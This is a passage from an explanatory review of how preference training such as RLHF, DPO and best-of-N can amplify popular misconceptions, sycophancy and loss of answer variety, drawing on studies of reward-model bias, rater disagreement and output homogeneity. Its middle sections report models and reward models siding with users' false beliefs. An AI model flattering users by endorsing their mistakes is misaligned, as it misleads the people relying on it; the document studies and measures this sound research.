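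As the table shows, a model that starts out 95% correct can still end up mostly wrong at high pressure. Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively immune. That holds at modest pressure, but at high pressure m₁ grows large enough to outweigh the small factor. To be immune at β = 5, a model would have to start out much more confident. If P began at one in 10,000, it would still be below 1% afterwards.

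When pressure is very weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change is roughly β·p(1 − p) times the mean reward gap. This gap is the average score of answers with the trait minus the average score of those without it. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives P a gain of 2.1 points from an even start, which matches the exact result. At β = 5, it gives a gain of 106 points, which is impossible. The sign of the mean gap therefore predicts the direction of change under weak pressure, but less reliably under strong pressure.

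Developers can also skip further training and keep the highest-scoring of N answers. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching identity for this method, in which the average of g changes by N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. In the two-answer example, best-of-N returns P unless all N draws are T. If the starting model gives P 5% of the time, best-of-N returns P more often than T with 14 draws, and 96% of the time with 64. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so a 51% majority of raters has the same effect as a 99% majority. The effect is milder in practice because well-written true answers outscore clumsy statements of the myth.

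### Why a majority of raters may not be enough

Shapira and colleagues show that false answers can win most comparisons with true ones without scoring higher on average. When a Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices exactly, the mean reward gap between false and true answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the false one. Strong preferences weigh heavily in this average, so a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the true answer can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer the false one.

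Take two invented cases in which raters choose the false answer 54% of the time:

- Nine in ten versions of the myth are reasonable and beat the correct answer 60% of the time. The tenth tells the family to wait a month, and wins 1% of the time. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09.
- All versions of the myth are equally good. Nine in ten correct answers are ordinary and lose to the myth 60% of the time. The tenth explains whom to call and what to have ready, and wins 99% of the time. The average log-odds is again −0.09.

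In both cases the majority favours the myth, the truth scores higher on average, and very weak training makes the myth slightly less common. But at β = 1, from an even start, the myth rises to 57% in the first case and falls to 9% in the second. This is because exponential weighting gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers. In the first case, training removes the dreadful version of the myth and keeps the reasonable ones. In the second, the model learns to repeat the excellent correct answer.

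Shapira and colleagues prove their point with a construction of the first kind, where the majority loses only under weak pressure. The second case is more hopeful for overcoming popular misconceptions, because a minority of outstanding true answers can beat a majority preference for the false one. But the starting model must produce such answers often enough for training to find them.

Bradley-Terry may also fit the choices badly. Its scores imply a consistent ranking, but raters with different priorities can collectively prefer answers in a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, where a and b agree with the user's mistake and c and d correct it. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%. The average log-odds in comparisons between the two groups favours agreement (0.32), but the best-fitting scores slightly favour correction (a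 gap of −0.07).

They also prove a limit on this kind of reversal. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the reward gap can fall below the average log-odds by at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the limit is 0.22, which is too small to cancel a gap of 0.85.

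### What happened with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models actually favour false answers, which can't be settled by mathematics alone. They used prompts that Sharma and colleagues had built to measure sycophancy. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and hesitantly suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer by asking whether it is sure.

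A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. It was instructed to support the user's position in 64 of them and to correct the mistake in the other 64. Three open reward models then scored the answers. The reward models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all three had been trained on human comparisons.

On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The rate was similar for all three reward models and across the sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer. Because answers that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, these reward models would push a language model towards the truth more often than away from it, even when the user has just suggested something false.

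Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. Different models wrote the two sets of answers, so the result at least doesn't depend on a single model's phrasing.

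They also found that a version of the model that had gone through RLHF sided with users' mistakes more often than the fine-tuned version. This can happen even if the gap favours correction on most prompts, because the effect of RLHF on each prompt also depends on how undecided the model was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with the user half the time on 35 of 100 prompts, and the gap there is 0.85 in favour of agreement. On the other 65, it agrees only 5% of the time, and the gap is 0.85 in favour of correction. At β = 1, RLHF raises agreement by 20 points on the first group and lowers it by about 3 on the second, where it had little room to fall. Overall, agreement rises by about 5 points.

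Several things could have distorted the 30% to 40% figure. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more assertive writing, and the reward models may have scored that style instead of the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, has no wrong answer. All three reward models are also small by commercial standards.

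Newer reward models, however, have a similar problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58%, so training on more recent data doesn't reliably fix the problem.

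The theorems apply unchanged to popular answers, because g can mark any trait. But in both experiments the user had stated a belief or challenged an answer, so the 30% to 40% figure doesn't estimate how often reward models favour popular misconceptions. The figure could be lower for neutral questions, which offer no reward for siding with the user. The dataset from Sharma and colleagues already contains a neutral version of each question, so repeating the scoring on those would take little work. A survey would still be needed to find out which false answers people believe.

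### Penalising agreement

If the reward gap causes the trouble, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. There is exactly one such model, and developers would reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected score:

r(y) − λ·A(y), where λ = max{0, (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀)}

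A(y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. In the 70/30 example, λ is 0.85, so the penalty cancels the reward gap. When the correction already has the higher reward, λ is 0 and training proceeds as usual.

The penalty only prevents training from making the model endorse the myth more often. If the starting model endorsed the myth 80% of the time, training with the penalty would leave that rate at 80%. Shapira and colleagues also haven't trained a model this way. They point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

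The method depends on A, which has to come from an automatic detector, such as a language model judge or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Before that, something has to recognise that the user's belief is false. People often imply beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief without repeating it. For example, "Many families give it a day before they call" doesn't tell anyone to wait 24 hours, but it does little to correct the idea that they should. Training a model against an imperfect detector also rewards it for wording that the detector misses.

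A reward model's preference for agreement may also be hard to remove. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from five reward models by deleting the direction in each model's internal activations that best separated agreeing answers from the rest. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or making the model worse in some other way. The same method worked much better on simpler features, such as length.

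A penalty can also move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. They also surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed the bias rather than moved it. The usual tests could not have detected such a shift because they score a fixed set of answers, not what the newly trained model writes. An agreement penalty could easily have similar side effects.

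Popular beliefs are even harder for a detector to handle. Penalising every popular answer would do serious harm, because most popular answers are true. The detector would therefore have to identify the false ones, and developers who had a detector that could do this could reward true answers directly, without considering popularity.

### Scores that raters would not have given

The 70/30 example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences. But a reward model is a neural network that scores answers no rater has seen, based on features that correlated with raters' past choices. A language model might then shift towards popular answers even if raters didn't favour them, which would count against any explanation that blames the raters.

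Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy), they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to have more or less of the feature while leaving the rest alone. Three people judged each pair, and four open reward models scored the same pairs. The reward models tended to prefer answers with more of the feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less (−0.12).

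The disagreement between people and reward models varied a lot by feature. People preferred the version with more jargon about 21% of the time, while reward models preferred it about 48% of the time. They preferred the longer answer 34% and 60% of the time, respectively. They mostly agreed on list formatting. Vagueness produced one of the largest disagreements, but because those questions needed expertise, the three human judges were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing.

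The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54% of the time, perhaps because better answers contain more technical terms. People who see two otherwise similar answers can tell that the jargon adds nothing, but the reward models had learned from data in which answers with jargon may have tended to be better. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with jargon was worse, the reward models chose jargon about 26 percentage points less often.

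Popularity could mislead a reward model in the same way. In most comparisons the popular answer is also the correct one, so an answer's resemblance to common opinion predicts whether raters will choose it. A reward model could learn to rely on that resemblance and score the 24-hour myth highly, even if most raters who saw that question would choose the truth. This is a conjecture, because popularity wasn't among the five features.

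On sycophancy, the feature closest to defaulting to popular beliefs, the reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, or slightly less. Only general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it much more often, roughly 75% to 85% of the time against about 50% for people. This gap matters for developers who replace human raters with such a model. However, the rewriting mostly made the tone more agreeable, so the results don't show how the reward models would handle a false statement. With 100 pairs, moderate differences could also be due to chance.

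Fein and colleagues found that the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. Several of the newer reward models also tended to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for length. Both biases would favour a blunt "wait 24 hours" over a careful correction. Fein and colleagues didn't collect human judgements of the same answers, so raters may well share these preferences.

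Pretraining can also influence the scores, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. An earlier test of this kind compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

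More generally, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data, so differences between raters can't explain it.

These are questions of value, and nobody has shown that reward models inherit factual misconceptions in the same way. If they do, Δ would still include an effect of pretraining. Δ measures change from the start of preference optimisation, which removes what the language model had learned from its pretraining text, but the reward model also learned from pretraining text. If that text repeats the 24-hour myth often enough, the myth could become more probable during preference optimisation even if raters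 were evenly split. Comparing two training runs, as in the first section, would avoid this, provided both reward models start from the same language model.

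## Familiar wording, disagreeing raters and the loss of minority answers

A model can settle on a single answer even if no rater believes anything false. Suppose someone asks what to do first when their brother hasn't come home. The starting model outputs "call the police" 60% of the time, "call his friends" 30%, and "try the local hospitals" 10%. Even if the three answers are equally good, preference optimisation can produce a model that suggests the police almost every time and hardly ever mentions the hospitals. This can happen because raters like familiar answers, or because they disagree in ways that a single score can't record.

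### A taste for the familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias and base the claim on older findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to find easily processed text more truthful.

Their model splits the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·ln π_base(y)

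Here r_true(y) is how good the answer really is. The second part uses the answer's log-probability under a base model as a measure of how familiar it is, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. Preference optimisation multiplies each starting probability by exp(β·r(y)), which gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(αβ·ln π_base(y))·exp(β·r_true(y)) = π_base(y)^(1+αβ)·exp(β·r_true(y))

If the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the missing brother, an exponent of 3 turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing these by their sum gives the third row of this table.

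| Exponent (1 + αβ) | Call the police | Call his friends | Try the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

A weak bias can produce an exponent of 3. An α of 0.57 is enough if the pressure is about 3.5, and with that α, raters choose the police over the friends only 60% of the time.

Typicality bias favours what people have written most often, which may differ from what most people believe. If the starting model gives the myth about missing persons 5% of the time, an exponent of 3 cuts that to about one answer in 7,000, before accounting for any difference in quality. If it gives the myth 60% of the time, the same exponent raises that to 77%. So the bias can make misconceptions less common on questions where accurate sources dominate the text, and it makes a misconception more common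 only where that misconception is already the more typical answer.

The formula also assumes that the starting probabilities and the measure of familiarity come from the same model. If training starts from a fine-tuned model instead, the bias pulls it towards answers typical of the pretraining text, which may not be the answers it was already most likely to give.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. They then used a Bradley-Terry regression to test whether the more probable answer also had the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5,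 each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave lower values, 0.46 and 0.49.

Chance is a very poor explanation for these results, but typicality may be a proxy for something else. A clear, well-organised answer is easier to predict than a muddled one, and is also more helpful. Longer answers often have a higher average probability per word, because later words are easier to predict from earlier ones, so a preference for length could look like a preference for familiar wording. The correctness ratings are also human judgements. If raters gave a popular myth and its correction the same score, the pair would count as matched, and α would include any preference for the myth.

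The estimate also can't go directly into the formula, because the regression used average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total, so a pressure of 3.5 gives an exponent of 1.02 instead of 3. The HelpSteer result is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

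In a broader check, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The models did so about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this agreement presumably reflects quality, since good answers can also be typical. Agreement was also above chance on the one dataset labeled by GPT-4, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

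### Getting the other answers back

Training can make an answer rare without erasing it from the model. Zhang and colleagues recover such answers with verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that a model trained to give the most typical response will give one typical joke when asked for a joke, but a typical range of jokes when asked for five with their probabilities.

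When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it answered "California" 5 times out of 100 and named 20 states. Across 40 such questions with at least 20 correct answers each, ordinary prompting produced an average of 10% of the correct answers in 100 tries. Verbalized sampling produced 67%, and a version spread over several turns produced 71%. In creative writing, poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with verbalized sampling as with ordinary prompting.

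Most of the improvement on the factual questions came from asking for a list. Asking for several answers without mentioning probabilities produced 64% of the correct ones. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking a model for all the answers, or worse. In one comparison with 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87% when asked for probabilities too. A small Llama model did about equally well both ways.

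The stated probabilities seem to help more with reflecting how common each answer is. Zhang and colleagues counted the answers to "Name a US state" in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents, as a stand-in for the models' pretraining text. The KL divergence between GPT-4.1's answers and those counts (lower means closer) was 0.54 for ordinary answers, 0.44 for a plain list and 0.14 for the stated probabilities. A plain list includes California and Wyoming once each, so it can't show that people write about California more. This is one toy question, and RedPajama is only a proxy for OpenAI's pretraining data.

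Verbalized sampling recovers more answers, but it made little difference to accuracy on 300 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Averaged across models, the top answer was right 31% of the time with ordinary prompting and 33% with verbalized sampling. The share of questions with at least one right answer out of five rose from 43% to 45%. So when the top answer was wrong, the other answers seldom included the right one.

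These results show that trained models can still produce answers they rarely give, but not that typicality bias made those answers rare. Asking for a list of answers would bring them back whatever had narrowed the default, including supervised fine-tuning, which also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as adding to other causes.

### Narrowing without any bias

One of those other causes is the training objective. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can lose variety because training worked exactly as specified. Mode collapse is when a model concentrates on one or a few answers when many would do. They argue that under common settings, the model that best meets the training objective puts most of its probability on a single kind of answer. This is true even though the objective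 includes the KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point and which developers often regard as protection against mode collapse.

The first of their two reasons is that small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to a pressure of 1,000. If two answers start out equally likely and score 0.80 and 0.79, the optimum favours the first by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. A reward model is unlikely to measure quality to a hundredth of a point, so at that pressure small quirks in its scoring can determine the default answer.

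The second reason applies when the rewards are equal, as they often are when a program marks every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Training then removes the wrong answers but leaves the ratios among the correct ones unchanged. If all three answers about the missing brother earn a 1, they stay at 60%, 30% and 10% however hard the developers train. An answer that starts at one in a million relative to its rivals also stays there. Equal rewards preserve an existing imbalance rather than create one, which helps explain why verifiable rewards don't bring back answers that earlier stages made rare.

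The opposite claim also has a proof. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The two results are mathematically compatible because a chance of one in 22,000 isn't zero, but someone who asks once is very unlikely to see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

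GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the missing-brother example with β = 1, the answer about friends would need a bonus of ln 2 = 0.69 and the answer about hospitals ln 6 = 1.79. This is equivalent to setting α to −1/β in the typicality formula, which makes the exponent zero and gives each answer a probability of one third. In their experiments, the method increased variety without lowering quality. But it relies on the reward to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If raters like the 24-hour myth well enough for it to count as good, the method will make the myth and the truth equally likely.

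### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who is judging it, so when raters disagree, the score has to be a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

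The reason lies in how developers fit the scores. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit makes each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b Pr(a preferred to b)

The left side grows with r(a), so an answer that wins more often in total must have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO ranks answers the same way, relative to their starting probabilities.

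With only two answers, the Borda winner is the one that most raters choose. With more, the Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another answer. Suppose raters choose the myth, "wait 24 hours", over the correct answer, "report at once", 55% of the time. Developers also include a terrible answer, "wait a month", which loses to "report at once" 95% of the time but to "wait 24 hours" only 80% of the time. The correct answer then wins (45 + 95)/2 = 70% of its comparisons on average, and the myth wins (55 + 80)/2 = 67.5%. If the developers drop "wait a month" from the comparisons, the myth has the higher score.

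The default can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the dataset, and collecting more ratings won't fix that. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups of raters and three answers. When the third answer's share of the sampled answers rises from 2% to 4%, the other two swap places in the ranking, even with unlimited data.

Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody much wants. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary gets the highest score, although the long and short ones satisfy raters more on average. But it beats each of them only 50.3% of the time, so even a pressure of 5 would barely make it more common. A factual counterpart might be "it depends on the police force, but many families wait a little while",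 which almost no one firmly believes but which offends nobody. Disagreement among raters can push a model towards such an answer instead of the popular one.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. The researchers estimated the preferences of three political groups and ranked the options by Borda count, which put "not too likely" first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in which options were compared produced a different winner. They did not train a model on these answers, and the ranking depends on how they turned survey responses into preferences.

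Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but never reaches the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from wealthy families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who most need the information are then less likely to get it, although no rater believed anything false about the grant.

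A rater's knowledge is also hidden context. A retired detective and a fan of crime dramas may disagree about missing persons, and their votes count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number. In their experiments, these models identified conflicts between ratings for helpfulness and ratings for harmlessness. Developers who saw a wide spread on the missing-person question would know that raters disagree and would have a good reason to look up the answer, but they wouldn't know from the spread which raters to believe.

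### What pooling can cost

Votes also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous ratings which answer satisfies people most on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate how bad the resulting choice can be.

They assume that each person gets a satisfaction, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each answer, and picks x over y with probability σ(b·(u(x) − u(y))). The number b measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it describes the raters and has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) The distortion of a training method is

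best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could end up with a third of the satisfaction available.

An example shows how this loss occurs. Suppose b = 5 and 20% of raters have a missing relative. They value the correct answer, "report at once", at 1 and the myth at 0. The other 80% are idly curious and value the familiar myth at 0.1 and the correct answer at 0. Raters in the first group pick the correct answer 99% of the time and those in the second group 38% of the time, so the overall vote is split 50 to 50, even though the correct answer's average utility is 0.20, two and a half times the myth's 0.08.

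Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind, with many answers, to prove that some loss is unavoidable. When each person rates only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

which is about 2.5 at b = 5 and roughly b/2 for large b. Their results for particular methods are as follows.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
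|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about b for large b, at most of order b² | can grow exponentially with b, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about b/2 | about b/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about b/2 | at least about b/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model equally close to the starting point. It does this without fitting scores, and it is the best possible method in the worst case. But the result still depends on how many raters prefer each answer. If 70% of raters choose a myth over the truth and those are the only two answers, Nash learning favours the myth, as RLHF does.

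The exponential result for RLHF depends on raters spending nearly all their time comparing answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the starting model almost never gives. The scores for a and b then mostly reflect how each fares against c, but the KL limit leaves the model to choose between a and b. When developers draw the comparisons from the starting model itself, Gölz and colleagues can prove only the milder lower bound, and they don't know whether distortion can be as bad. All of these figures are worst cases, and they measure satisfaction rather than truth, so a model that repeats the missing-persons myth would score well on distortion if people enjoyed hearing it.

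### When a majority knows more than its members

The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet is an argument for pooling judgements. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes the modern form, in which a group of people answer a question with two possible answers. If they judge independently and each is right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

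If 101 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because the individual mistakes mostly cancel out. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more raters makes it right even less often.

High optimisation pressure amplifies the majority's choice, much as a majority vote in a large jury does. If 60% of raters choose the true answer and the model starts out undecided, the trained model gives that answer 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. High pressure can therefore make the model much more accurate than its individual raters when most of them are right, which is a serious argument for using it. But when only 40% choose the true answer, the model gives it 12% of the time at β = 5 and 2% at β = 10.

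Raters' average accuracy doesn't show which of these cases applies, because accuracy varies by question. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 15% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a misconception is widespread. Their average accuracy is 60%. If they were right 60% of the time on every question, a majority vote of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time. Here, the vote would get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, for a total of about 75%. A million raters would do no better, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most raters share.

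The size of a majority can mislead for the same reason. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6, so it makes sense to trust a narrow majority less. The reward gap preserves the margin of the vote. But when raters share a misconception, a lopsided vote may only show how widespread it is. Sasahara and colleagues make the same point about panels of AI models, which may have learned from the same data. Unanimous errors can be much more common among these models than they would be if the models erred independently, so a developer who replaces 101 people with 101 copies of a judging model doesn't get 101 independent judgments.

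If developers knew how reliable each rater was, they could get better results by weighting votes than by counting them equally. When independent raters choose between two answers, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one vote from the first kind of rater outweighs five from the second. To estimate p, developers need test questions with known answers, including some on which popular belief is wrong. Otherwise, a rater who just repeats popular beliefs would seem highly reliable.

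## How alike model outputs are, and when they become so

A model's answers could narrow because raters prefer familiar wording, because optimisation pressure is high, or because a single score represents people who disagree. Finished models do give very similar answers, both when one model answers the same question repeatedly and when different models answer it. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured similarity reflects shared ideas, and about which training stage produces it.

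### How researchers measure sameness

Studies of long answers usually measure similarity with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Researchers sample many answers to one prompt and average the similarity over all pairs. The method works on any text, but the score reflects topic, format and phrasing as well as ideas. Two answers about a missing brother could score fairly high because both mention brothers and the police, even if one says to call the police now and the other says to wait a day.

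Another method uses a program to sort answers into semantic clusters, which are groups of answers that the program treats as meaning the same thing. The results can depend heavily on how similar two answers must be to share a cluster. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers from a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to each of 200 factual questions that people had typed into Google. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 77.5% of the questions at a similarity threshold of 0.80, 58% at 0.85, and 34% at 0.90.

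For short answers, counting how often each one occurs is enough to measure how alike they are. The model from the previous section suggests calling the police 60% of the time, calling friends 30% and trying the hospitals 10%, so the share of its most common (modal) answer is 60%. Its collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match, is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The inverse, about 2.2, is called an effective number of answers because a model choosing evenly among 2.2 answers would repeat itself equally often. If training moves the shares to 89%, 11% and 0.4%, the effective number falls to about 1.3.

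Collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, can be measured without a list of suspicious answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applied it to stories by 20 models. On average, two characters drawn at random from the same model's output shared a name 7.3% of the time. When a prompt banned the usual names, the models began repeating other names, which a count of the banned names would have missed. But counting exact matches treats "ring the police" and "call the police" as different answers, so the measure works best when answers are a single word.

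### Long answers to the same prompt

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended queries that people had typed to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They chose 100 of these queries and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

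Answers from different models were nearly as alike as answers from a single model, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers to the same prompt would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs should score low anyway, because answers like a motto and a recipe share neither topic nor format. One version of their paper acknowledges this and says the comparison is only a reference for the scale.

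Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. They identified these pairs once by clustering the embeddings and once with labels from a language model. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence, even though their ideas differed. But pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the convergence is real. Neither study had people answer the same prompts, so nobody knows how alike 50 human answers would be.

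The two papers also disagree about models' metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors from 25 models formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from a different set of models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers made up 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%.

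The correction therefore makes the answers to this prompt look more uniform, with one dominant metaphor instead of two. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so metaphors are generally more varied than the ones about time. The rarer metaphors do appear under the ordinary prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, much as verbalized sampling did in the previous section.

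Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgements per example for part of their data. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A reward model could therefore be a poor guide on prompts with several acceptable answers.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words. It gave 105 models 96 short prompts, almost all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and ran each prompt eight times per model. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. The top answer's share was 58% in the median category, and only 23% for virtues, where the top answer was honesty.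 When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

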